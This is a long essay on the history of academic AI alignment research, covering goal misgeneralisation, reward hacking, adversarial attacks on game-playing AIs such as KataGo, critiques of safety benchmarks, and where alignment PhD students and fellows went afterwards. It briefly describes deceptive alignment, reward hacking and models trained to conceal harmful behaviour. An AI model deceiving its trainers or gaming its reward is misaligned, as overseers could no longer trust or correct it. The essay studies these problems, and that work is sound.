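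They also acknowledged that their tests didn't show whether the network was internally searching for ways to reach a goal, which had been the original question. Hubinger and colleagues had been particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system understands what its trainers want and goes along with it to serve some other goal. The experiment confirmed the part of the argument that was easiest to test, but the CoinRun players had no memory of earlier frames, so they could hardly have planned a deception.

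### Later work on wrong goals

Rohin Shah had proposed the name "goal misgeneralisation". In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), he and his colleagues repeated the CoinRun test and got the same result. They also found that a player trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them wherever they were placed in the test.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines whether a different training method could prevent the problem. Suppose the coin is at the end in 99 of every 100 training levels. A player that always runs right gets 99% of the possible reward, so a method that requires only a nearly optimal average may produce this player. Regret is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the player's actual score. In the remaining level, this player's regret is the full value of the coin, so a method that minimises the largest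 regret would rule this player out.

The paper proves a general version of this result and tests it in grid worlds. Training on randomly varied worlds led to wrong goals. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the best solution. A developer would still have to include levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one, which is hard if nobody has thought of the wrong one.

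Cassidy Laidlaw and others did similar work on reward hacking, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described in 2016 without defining it precisely. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), they start from a base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, such as typical human driving. A proxy is a reasonable stand-in for the true reward $R$ if the two are correlated under the base policy. A policy $\pi$ that optimises the proxy is reward hacking if it gets less true reward than the base policy, or $J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi_{\text{base}})$.

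Their example is traffic, where a higher average speed normally goes with shorter commutes. Suppose commutes average 20 minutes with human drivers. A system that controls some of the cars might raise the average speed by holding a few of them on a slip road indefinitely. The system is reward hacking if the average commute rises to 25 minutes, but not if it falls to 19, even if a better system could have reached 15. The definition gives researchers a clear threshold, but it depends on having a base policy that people consider acceptable. Human driving is an obvious choice, but there may be no equivalent for a task that no person can do.

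### Looking for the worst case

An average score can hide a rare failure that an opponent could learn to cause. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues looked for such failures in games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers took a runner that another team had trained, kept it fixed, and used trial and error to train a new blocker to beat it.

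The new blocker learned to fall over and lie in a contorted position. It never stood up, yet it won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%. It trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner did.

Gleave and his co-authors then stopped the runner from seeing where its opponent was. Against a normal blocker, this made the runner worse, and the blocker's share of wins rose from 47% to 78%. Against the fallen blocker, the runner now won 99% of games, so it must have been losing because of what it saw. An unusual opponent wasn't enough to make the runner lose, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

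They also tried the obvious defence of training the runner against the fallen blocker. This worked against that blocker, but when they repeated the attack, they found a new blocker that won by physically getting in the way.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems more capable than the simulated runners would have fewer weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. The researchers then changed KataGo so that it couldn't lose this way, and trained a second attacker.

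The second attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing well above human level, although it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of games. It otherwise played so badly that it lost to amateurs. Human experts could learn the trick and use it against several superhuman programs.

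KataGo's developer began adding examples of such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- After training on the added positions, KataGo never lost to the original attacker. With further training, the attacker won 92% of games, using 8% as much computing power as the defence.
- Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn produced a program that beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker that had seen none of those rounds still won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, when the defender searched 512 positions per move.
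- Tseng and his co-authors also trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. The ring attack beat that too.

The Go results are strong evidence that a system can be very good on average and still make exploitable errors, at least if it learns by playing against itself. Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because the programs are far better than people and an attacker can only make legal moves.

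The connection with alignment is less direct. Developers often use one network to score another's behaviour during training. The network being trained is rewarded for finding any mistake in the scoring network, much as the attacker was rewarded for finding KataGo's. If the scoring network has an error as obscure as the one involving the ring of stones, the network being trained may find it before a person does.

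A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different attacker might have succeeded. Researchers have since tried to search more widely. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an automatic search that found many situations in which a strong football-playing program makes tactical mistakes, including some in which weaker programs did better. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that the best settings for attacking one system often don't work on another, so testing with a few attackers can make a system look more robust than it is. The study used 6 to 14 times as many attacker settings as earlier studies.

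### Hendrycks and the benchmark

Dan Hendrycks, one of Open Philanthropy's fellows, produced several of the most widely used benchmarks as a doctoral student at Berkeley. His early benchmarks tested whether image classifiers could handle fog, blur and difficult photographs. ETHICS tested whether language models could recognise everyday moral norms.

His best-known benchmark, MMLU, comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would give. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. These scores made the large effect of size easy to see, and later developers could report their own models' scores on the same questions.

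Benchmarks suit academic research. A student can build one without training a large model, other researchers cite it whenever they use it, and it remains useful until models answer nearly everything correctly. The weakness of benchmarks for safety research is that a better score may only mean that the model is more capable.

### "Safetywashing"

Hendrycks later founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and returned to this weakness there. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), with Hendrycks as senior author, measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. The title means presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

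Ren and his co-authors first collected the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, and put each benchmark on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's score on it as the measure of its general capability. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which ranges from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse. For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy on a standard set of photographs.

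| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | recognises difficult photographs | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | knows everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | answers hard science questions | 77.7% |
| GCG | resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
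| Sycophancy | doesn't just agree with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Hendrycks's own ImageNet-A and ETHICS were among the most closely tied. The researchers also found that more capable models were more sycophantic and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so ordinary progress was making some problems worse.

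The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24 because it also rewards accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

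### Objections and later audits

Ren and his co-authors accepted that a highly correlated property can still be important, but argued that safety researchers should leave such properties to ordinary progress and work on problems that will persist as models grow. That advice assumes the trend will continue. Steinhardt argued that larger systems can behave in new ways, so a ranking of chatbots from 2024 may not predict what a much more capable system will do.

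Some of the benchmarks were also poor examples of the research they were supposed to represent. GPQA was designed for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do, but a model's own accuracy on GPQA doesn't show whether they can. MT-Bench measures whether a chatbot's answers are likely to please people, which is much narrower than whether an advanced system pursues the goals its designers intended. Ren and colleagues anticipated this kind of complaint, replying that companies often ignore a benchmark's stated purpose if a higher score looks good.

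The strongest conclusion Ren and his co-authors drew was that alignment theory, in which researchers reason from large risks to particular technical problems, is "a counterproductive paradigm" for machine-learning research, though they allowed that speculation can help identify possible failures. The correlations don't support a claim that broad. They show that several popular measures were bad, and that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which ones. The CoinRun experiment is a counterexample, since Hubinger and his co-authors had correctly described the failure two years earlier by reasoning about it.

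Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later checked safety benchmarks in more detail in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They expected tests of the same property to rank the models in a similar order, but for safety properties the agreement was often weak. So a test's low correlation with capability doesn't show that it measures safety, because it may measure something that other tests of the same property don't. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, which companies often report as their only measure of social bias, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

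In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, five independent researchers (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests for AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks. In one test, R-Judge, a model must spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. Always answering "unsafe" gave a score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The scoring method was standard, but it gives no direct credit for recognising safe behaviour.

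Their results also show that small samples can mislead. Among seven models, those that did better on one part of R-Judge seemed to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. *Safetywashing* uses a larger sample of 26 chatbots, but many of them came from the same few developers, so its smaller correlations could also change with a different selection.

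Researchers have continued to produce new benchmarks faster than they have settled these problems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 agent benchmarks and concludes that they address many risks but still use immature methods. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that their designers have largely overlooked what engineers in other fields know about measuring risk.

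### What conferences reward

Conference reviewers look for a clear new result that they can check in a few hours, which the student-led studies above were good at providing. Langosco and his co-authors modified a well-known set of games, and Gleave and Wang attacked systems that other people had trained and published, so reviewers could be fairly sure that the researchers hadn't built a weak system just to show that it failed. Being first also helps, and one convincing example is enough to show that a failure is possible.

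Reviewers have less reason to accept a careful replication than a new result. Shah and his colleagues put their replication of the CoinRun result in an appendix, although it was useful evidence that the result was reliable. Long arguments about systems that don't exist yet are even harder to publish, because there is no baseline to beat and reviewers can't run the systems.

Conference deadlines also affect who is credited for research. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind ran the grid-world test of the definition of goal misgeneralisation, but his name is missing from the official submission because he joined after the conference's deadline for adding authors. Deadlines also discourage students from pursuing questions that might take two years and produce no results.

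Researchers may also drop the more careful version of a measure. According to Ren and colleagues, early work on image classifiers used robustness measures that accounted for general accuracy, but later researchers moved to simpler ones that rose with accuracy. Progress is easier to report on a measure that improves whenever models do.

The main criticism of the academic route is that measurable problems crowd out important ones. The history of learned optimisation partly supports this. Researchers tested wrong goals in small games within two years, but they could not test deceptive alignment, which was more worrying, until systems were capable of it. The many weak safety benchmarks are further evidence that a result can be easy to publish without being very informative.

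Some of these students would probably have worked on ordinary machine learning otherwise, since they were trained for it and their advisors had grants for it. In those cases, their experiments would not have crowded out work on the more important problem. The experiments also revealed facts that nobody had reached by argument, such as the different goals of the actor and the critic, or KataGo's failure to recognize rings of stones. The criticism is more convincing for researchers who had the time and funding to choose freely and still picked a problem because it was easy to score.

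### Why did the field change?

Academic training is one possible cause of the shift towards experiments, but other things changed in the same years. Researchers became able to experiment on capable language models, people with different backgrounds entered the field, and funders who favoured machine learning had more money to give.

If training was the main cause, the new methods should have arrived with the students, before language models were widely available, and people without doctoral training should have been slower to adopt them. The timing fits, since the Berkeley work on assistance games began in 2016 and Gleave's team published its attacks in 2019, a year before outsiders could use GPT-3. The evidence fits the second prediction poorly. Chris Olah, who has no university degree, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and became a leading experimenter on the inner workings of neural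 networks. Cody Wild, one of Gleave's co-authors, was a research engineer from industry. Evan Hubinger, who has no PhD, later led experiments at Anthropic on language models trained to conceal harmful behaviour.

Hubinger's case better fits the second explanation, that language models caused the change. If they did, experiments should have become more common after about 2020 among all kinds of researchers, including former theorists. By 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues could test up to 22 models over the internet without belonging to a university or a company. Language models also made old questions testable, since a system that can read about its own training can at least try to deceive its trainers. But they explain the spread of experiments better than the start, because some of the work began before language models were useful, when training a CoinRun player was already cheap.

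Selection would mean that entrants used these methods before they took up alignment and kept using them. This fits Hendrycks, whose first benchmarks were ordinary work on image classifiers, and Shah, who moved from program synthesis. It also fits Oesterheld, who kept working on decision theory, but not Filan, who moved from idealised agents to trained networks during his PhD. Nobody has followed a large enough group of students to say which pattern is more common.

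It is hard to tell how much funders changed what researchers worked on and how much they shaped the field by choosing whom to support. Open Philanthropy announced in 2016 that it wanted mainstream machine-learning researchers to work on AI risk, and it later helped to pay for the goal misgeneralisation study. It probably had more effect through the people it chose to support than by directly changing what they worked on. MIRI kept its old questions after receiving millions of dollars, although a direct effect should have led it to drop them. A direct effect should also have moved the first fellows quickly towards alignment, which they did not describe as their work when they were chosen in 2018. Ren and colleagues suggested that some researchers relabel work on capabilities as safety to win grants, which is plausible, but they did not measure how often it happens.

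Most likely, students and their advisors brought the methods in, with help from funders who preferred such people, and language models then made experiments attractive to nearly everyone. This record cannot show how much the training itself contributed, because the students who received it had chosen it.

The goal misgeneralisation study shows, as few papers do, what a professor added to a project. Its first authors met through AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers work on research in small teams, and they seem to have designed and run the CoinRun test before David Krueger joined them. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Krueger became involved after the first public version. He helped turn the team's result into a paper that the rest of the field would read: he proposed the formal definition, suggested a maze experiment that gradually widened the area in which the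 reward could appear, and did much of the writing for the version accepted by the ICML conference.

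## Where did the students and fellows go afterwards?

Eighteen of CHAI's doctoral students have finished or moved on. Eight went to AI companies, five to non-profits that work on AI safety or train people for it, three to universities and two to other firms. The fellows' later careers are much harder to follow. Open Philanthropy's biographies describe its fellows only at the time of the award. The Future of Life Institute praises its fellows for joining leading institutions, but gives a current job for just one, Zhijing Jin.

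### A tally from public lists

CHAI lists 15 former doctoral students as alumni, but three others should be counted with them. It lists Scott Emmons, who took his PhD under Russell and now works at Google DeepMind, as an affiliate. It still lists Niklas Lauffer and Hanlin Zhu, whom Russell co-advised, as students, although BAIR (2026), Berkeley's AI research lab, included both in this year's graduating class. Lauffer works on AI safety and was going to Google DeepMind. Zhu studies how language models reason and was going to OpenAI. Counting Lauffer but not Zhu would overstate CHAI's record of producing safety researchers.

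The table adds Open Philanthropy's 41 fellows and FLI's 17, on these rules:

- The last column counts each person once. Five people held both fellowships, and three of Open Philanthropy's fellows (Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks and Smitha Milli) are also CHAI alumni.
- The job is the latest one on public record, whether from CHAI, an employer, a news report or the person's own biography.
- A company job counts as safety work only if the person's role there is clearly about safety. Having studied safety during the PhD is not enough.
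- Fellows with no confirmed later job count as unknown, including those who are probably still students.

| Latest confirmed job | CHAI students | Open Philanthropy fellows | FLI fellows | People, counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 3 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Safety or field-building non-profit | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| AI company, safety work | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| AI company, other work | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
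| AI company, role unclear | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Other firm | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unknown | 0 | 30 | 15 | 41 |
| All | 18 | 41 | 17 | 68 |

The three people in safety jobs at companies are Rohin Shah, on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team; Sam Toyer, on OpenAI's model safety team; and Ethan Perez, who joined Anthropic. The three doing other work are Noam Brown, at OpenAI; Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the language-model company Cohere; and Milli, who works at Meta, studying how ranking algorithms affect users. Milli's research would count as alignment work under a broader definition.

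The five unclear cases are Emmons, Lauffer, Zhu, Michael Dennis at Google DeepMind and Olivia Watkins at OpenAI. Emmons and Lauffer worked on safety as students and may well still do so.

At least eight of the 18 CHAI students now work mainly on AI safety or support people who do: Shah, Toyer, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, and the five at non-profits. Including Emmons and Lauffer would bring the total to ten. No comparable estimate is possible for Open Philanthropy's fellows. The number working mainly on safety could be from three to 33, excluding the five professors, whose subjects vary.

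People listed as "unknown" may still work in the field. At least six of FLI's fellows are in the classes of 2024 to 2026 and have probably not graduated, and most of the others must have a personal website or an employer who could confirm what they do. The missing data also distort the rest of the table, because universities publish a page for every professor while companies seldom do so for their researchers. The unknown group therefore probably includes a larger share of company staff than the known one.

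### How far to trust CHAI's list

Some of CHAI's entries are years old. Hadfield-Menell's still lists his MIT job as upcoming, though it began in July 2021. The page lists Thanard Kurutach at Cruise, the driverless-car company that CHAI announced he was joining after his PhD. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so he has probably moved on.

A graduate's first job can also be a poor guide to their later career. When Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Vael Gates graduated, CHAI (2021) announced that both were taking postdocs, Gilbert at Cornell Tech and Gates at Stanford, where Gates planned an ethnography of AI researchers. A tally made that summer would have counted both as academics, but Gilbert now runs a company, Hortus AI, and Gates is head of community at FAR.AI, the safety organisation that Gleave co-founded.

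Some students and fellows began alignment research during the PhD and left for jobs before finishing it. Lawrence Chan had moved to METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, by January 2023, and CHAI describes him as still pursuing his PhD. CHAI also gives no finishing date for Daniel Filan, who is a research manager at MATS. Among Open Philanthropy's fellows, Collin Burns was about to start at Berkeley in spring 2021 and was publishing research from OpenAI by the end of 2023, so he very probably left before finishing.

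The Berkeley class of 2026 gives some idea of where AI graduates go when they weren't selected for an interest in alignment. BAIR's showcase lists 37 people, 21 of whom gave a definite next job. Sixteen were going to companies, four to universities and one, Haozhi Qi, to both. None was going to a safety non-profit, and only Lauffer described AI safety as the focus of his research. A few worked on related subjects. Lisa Dunlap, for example, audited generative models and was joining Anthropic, and Sampada Deglurkar worked on safety guarantees for robots and aircraft.

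Ten of the 18 CHAI graduates are at companies, a smaller share than in the Berkeley class, and five are at safety non-profits. The comparison is loose, because it sets the class's first jobs in 2026 against the later jobs of CHAI students who graduated over nine years, and Lauffer and Zhu are in both groups. Still, the large number of CHAI students in industry needs no special explanation, since most of their classmates go there too. The jobs at non-profits are more unusual, and several of those non-profits did not exist when these students started.

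### Four careers

Adam Gleave arrived at Berkeley in 2017 with a master's degree from Cambridge's machine-learning group. During his PhD he worked on reward learning and on attacking game-playing systems. His biography for the Foresight Institute also mentions a period at DeepMind, where he worked with the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving. In 2022, a year before he finished his PhD, he co-founded FAR.AI, which is neither a university nor a company, and became its chief executive. He says its purpose is to incubate and accelerate new alignment research agendas. The research on attacking Go programs continued there, with staff who did not each need to produce a thesis from it.

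Ethan Perez did his PhD at New York University, with no alignment centre around him. He worked with Kyunghyun Cho and with Douwe Kiela of Facebook's research lab. When Open Philanthropy chose him in 2020, he wanted to build systems that could answer questions people cannot. Ordinary supervised learning can't do this even in principle, because it relies on people to provide the right answers for a system to copy.

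At Anthropic he kept working on the same problem. He helped test debate, in which two language models argue for opposite answers and a judge with less knowledge than either decides between them. He was also a senior member of the team, led by Evan Hubinger, that trained models to conceal harmful behaviour. He is the clearest example in the tally of a fellow who took a safety question from a university to a company, where he had more capable models to study it with.

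Noam Brown also carried one idea from his PhD into companies, but it concerned capability. His poker program Libratus, built at Carnegie Mellon, did much of its reasoning during play, working out its next move when it reached a difficult position. At Facebook, later Meta, he helped make programs that played six-player poker and Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. He moved to OpenAI in 2023 and worked on o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. The Information (2026) still described him as an OpenAI researcher in July.

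Stephen Casper, an FLI fellow, finished his PhD at MIT under Hadfield-Menell, spent a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute and is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School. The school also lists him as a writer of the *International AI Safety Report* and a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, two attempts to summarise the research for governments. Hadfield-Menell became a professor in 2021, and one of his students got a faculty job only about five years later. But Casper's students will be in a policy school, and some will study law or government instead of training networks.

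Peter Henderson, from Open Philanthropy's 2020 class, made a similar move. He earned a law degree and a PhD at Stanford and, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Peter Henderson*, holds a joint post at Princeton in computer science and public affairs. Neither career fits the usual picture of a machine-learning PhD leading to a technical faculty job or a company lab.

### Does a job at an AI company count as success?

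The two funders would judge a fellow's move to an AI company differently. Open Philanthropy asked its fellows to do whatever they thought would most improve the outcome of AI progress, so a fellow who joined OpenAI for that reason was keeping to the terms. FLI considers such a move harmful, even to a safety team, and now asks fellows who make it for half their pay. The two jointly funded five fellows, and if one of them took a safety job at Anthropic, Open Philanthropy could count the grant as a success while FLI counted it as a loss.

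People who favour company jobs argue that insiders can influence a model before its release. Suppose a researcher finds that a common training method makes models hide their mistakes. At a university, she publishes the result and hopes that someone at each company reads it. Inside a company, she can repeat the experiment on the model about to be released and show the results to the people who will train the next one. They also argue that companies will fill these jobs anyway, so if everyone with an alignment PhD refuses them, the people who decide whether a model is safe may know less about safety and worry less about it.

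The premise of that last argument also weakens it a little. If the company could easily hire someone nearly as good, a fellow who joins adds only the difference between her work and that person's. She matters most when candidates are scarce, or when she would object to something her replacement would let pass.

Critics usually argue that safety teams make the AI race look respectable. Casper went further in an interview with Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, saying he wanted to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Shapira, who himself wants a pause in AI development, was taken aback to hear that alignment teams should do less. The worry is that if a company could perfectly control its system, the system's power would go to whoever owned it, whether or not anyone could control the company.

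This is a serious objection, but it applies more to the research topic than to the employer. A reliable way to make a system obey its developer helps every company if a professor publishes it, and only Anthropic if an employee there keeps it secret. If Casper is right, moving alignment researchers from companies to universities would solve little unless they also changed topics. FLI's objection is about the employer, so a person could accept either objection and reject the other.

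Collin Burns's career exposed a risk of working for an AI company that neither side had discussed much. After working at OpenAI and Anthropic, he was to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, however, treats Burns as having held the post, and repeats a Washington Post report that officials removed him when the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

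On either account, he came close to one of the most influential safety jobs in the American government. His time at the companies probably helped to qualify him, and if the Post was right, it also lost him the job. This is one case under one administration, but a fellow who joins a company now has some reason to consider which later employers will hold that job against her.

Settling the dispute would require knowing what safety staff have changed. A useful record would include training methods a company dropped and releases it delayed on their advice, and occasions when managers overruled them. The companies have most of this information and publish little of it. Job titles are a poor substitute, because someone on a safety team may spend a year making a chatbot more pleasant to use, while someone on a general research team may find out how a model represents a lie. The table therefore can't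 show that the three confirmed safety jobs did any good, or that Brown's and Gomez's work did harm. It does show that counting all 11 people at AI companies as successes, or all 11 as failures, would treat very different jobs as the same.

### Did the fellowships speed up AI?

A critic can fairly say that a programme meant to reduce the risks from AI gave money and prestige to two people who went on to make AI more capable. Gomez is the strongest example. He had already co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, when Open Philanthropy selected him in 2019, and he co-founded Cohere the same year. The other obvious example is Brown, for his work on reasoning.

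The best reply is that Brown and Gomez would have followed similar paths without the fellowship. Brown had beaten top poker professionals before he became a fellow, and Gomez's most influential paper was already two years old when he became one. Both could have found other funding, and companies were already competing for people like them.

But the same reply weakens the case for crediting the fellowship with its successes. If money made no difference to Brown because he was already committed to his subject, it may have made no difference to Gleave for the same reason. A defender who credits the fellowship for Gleave but doesn't blame it for Brown needs a reason to think the money had more effect on safety work. One reason is that in 2018 a student who wanted to study alignment had very few funders to turn to, while one who wanted to improve a poker program had many, so an extra fellowship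 was more likely to change what the alignment student did. This argument is weaker for the class of 2022, because by then FLI was also funding alignment students.

How much harm the fellowships could have done depends heavily on how much individual researchers matter. If the fellowships led five people, who would otherwise have left AI, to spend five years each making it more capable, in a field of 10,000 such researchers, they would add 25 researcher-years to 50,000. That is 0.05%, and would bring progress forward by about a day over the five years. If each of the five contributed as much as 100 average researchers, the figure would rise to 5%, or three months. Open Philanthropy can't easily assume that the lower figure is right, since it chose its fellows believing that exceptionally able people make an exceptional difference.

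Successful alignment research can also speed up AI, though this effect is harder to trace. A system that learns what its users want is safer in one respect and also easier to sell. Developers used people's ratings to turn language models that only continued a text into chatbots that follow instructions, and the popularity of those chatbots brought far more investment into the field. Reward learning was on Open Philanthropy's list of suggested topics and central to CHAI's programme. But the companies' own researchers did most of the work that made chatbots possible, so it would be wrong to hold the students responsible for much of the speed-up.

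Evidence on this would have to connect particular results to the products that used them. A researcher could start by finding out which of the fellows' papers companies built on, and whether someone else was about to publish the same results. Citation counts are inadequate because a company can use a method without citing it, and researchers often cite papers they don't use.

### What would they have done without the money?

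Gleave was in his fifth year when he became a fellow. He had published his first attacks on game-playing systems three years earlier and had helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund since 2020. The fellowship may have made the end of his PhD easier, but it can't have brought him to alignment. Its effect on Hendrycks is less clear. When Open Philanthropy chose him in his second year, he was already working on robustness and Jacob Steinhardt was already one of his advisors, but most of his best-known benchmarks came later.

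The money is more likely to have made a difference to Perez, because his advisors, Cho and Kiela, did not specialise in alignment and he had several years of the PhD left. A stipend of his own would have let him pursue a question that their grants didn't cover. But he may not have needed it, since Cho and Kiela might have been happy to pay for the same research.

The CHAI students are a rough comparison group for the fellows. Fifteen of the 18 held neither fellowship, and six of those 15 clearly work on safety now: Shah, Toyer, Gates, Chan, Filan and Hadfield-Menell. So a student could reach a career in safety without a fellowship. But Open Philanthropy had given CHAI millions of dollars, and some of these students would have had a harder time finding an advisor or colleagues without that money. We are therefore comparing two ways of receiving a funder's help, and can learn little about students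 who received none.

The fellowship's cost per extra researcher depends almost entirely on this unknown. Open Philanthropy committed up to $8.9 million to 41 people. If a quarter of them work on safety because of the money, each extra researcher cost about $870,000. If only one in twenty does, the figure is about $4.3 million. The first might compare well with other ways of getting an experienced researcher into the field, but the second probably wouldn't. Neither figure includes the benefit to fellows who would have worked on safety anyway but did it better with more freedom.

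Several organisations can also claim credit for the same person. Gleave appears in the records of both CHAI and Open Philanthropy, and each could reasonably cite FAR.AI as a result of its support. This overlap is also common in shorter programmes. *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go* covers more than 600 participants and alumni of nine such programmes, including MATS and ERA. Over 10% did another fellowship afterwards, and almost a third of those at ERA had done another before or after. If each programme counts every participant who later gets a safety job, the combined total will exceed the number of people hired.

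One person went through those 600 profiles by hand. Following up the 41 unknown careers in the table would take much less work and would settle where people went, though not why. The end of Open Philanthropy's fellowship in 2022 is a poor test of why. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and public interest in AI risk rose so much that any effect of the missing fellowships on how many doctoral students took up alignment would be hard to detect.

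Open Philanthropy already has a better source, its applicants' research statements. Someone with access could identify the fellows who had no plans to work on alignment and look up what they do now. If some had changed direction, that person could ask them when they did so and who persuaded them.

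## Is a PhD still a good way into alignment research?

In March 2018 Jan Leike, who then worked on AI safety at DeepMind, recommended a machine-learning PhD to anyone in a position to do one. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that the field most lacked people with that degree or equivalent experience. A reader of the career guide *AI safety researcher career review* later commented that such advice might have become less true, citing a newer interview with Leike. The reader also wanted the guide to discuss what a student gives up by starting a PhD when advanced AI may be close.

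A student deciding in autumn 2026 whether to do a PhD has fewer fellowships to apply for, because FLI has paused its own. She has to compare what the degree would teach her with the research she could otherwise do in that time, and nobody has measured either well.

### Gleave's case for the degree

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) makes the fullest argument for the degree. The opinions are mainly Adam Gleave's, and his co-authors drafted the post from conversations with him. He recommends a PhD for future research leads, who generate research ideas, choose among them and decide what to do when the results come in. He doesn't think most people in AI safety need one. In his view, someone who wants to become very good at carrying out experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a strong team, and a PhD is of limited use for jobs in operations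 or communications.

Gleave's argument starts from the claim that research leads are scarce. Beginners are plentiful, and applications to MATS, the mentoring programme, rose about twentyfold in three years, until getting in was nearly as hard as getting into Harvard, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. If many able people want to learn and few can direct them, more research leads would help. But the competition for places could also mean that the field lacks the money to pay newcomers. Gleave also accepts that new leads would add little if existing research agendas are more or less adequate, because the most valuable work would then be to scale them up.

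He also argues that people learn to judge ideas by getting frequent feedback on their own ideas. Testing an idea can take six months, so someone working alone might test ten ideas in five years. An experienced mentor can often recognise a dead end as soon as she hears about it. A student who brought her one idea a week, 45 weeks a year, would get 225 reactions in the same five years.

A mentor's reaction is only a prediction, though, and a student who learns to match it will also learn the mentor's mistakes. Gleave therefore advises students to study the reasoning of as many good researchers as they can, including other professors, postdocs and senior students. He treats disagreeing with one's advisor as a sign of progress.

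In his view, doctoral programmes supply this kind of feedback and give students a reason to use it. A student has to produce her own ideas, and has three to five years of funding to try two or more ambitious ones. Her advisor wants her to publish well and get a good job, because other academics judge advisors partly by what their students achieve. Professors in top departments often have at least ten years' research experience, which makes them comparable to senior team leaders at the big companies.

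Gleave thinks the alternatives are usually worse. Independent researchers work alone and have to find their own mentors. He considers an hour of mentoring every other week the minimum most people need, and few experienced researchers can spare that for a stranger. The lack of a mentor matters less in subjects where experiments are quick, such as some interpretability research. Engineers at companies have experienced colleagues, but managers often choose the topics, so the engineers get little practice choosing their own. Non-profits such as Redwood and METR often have set agendas too, and their staff are often more junior.

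80,000 Hours similarly told readers in its 2023 *AI safety technical research career review* that a place on a top-ten machine-learning PhD would put them on track to become research leads. Gleave was one of the guide's three reviewers, so it isn't an independent second opinion.

Gleave acknowledges that the argument depends most on the quality of the advisor and colleagues. He thinks an engineering job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. That limits his recommendation to a fairly small number of places. One commenter on the post objected that the best programmes are so competitive that a student may have to devote most of her undergraduate years to research to have a chance of getting in.

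Some programmes let students choose an advisor after they arrive. *Should you do a PhD?* points out that this gives students time to get to know potential advisors, but that they have few to choose from. If the only professor interested in alignment goes on leave in the first year, a student may be left without an advisor who can help her.

### What the degree doesn't teach

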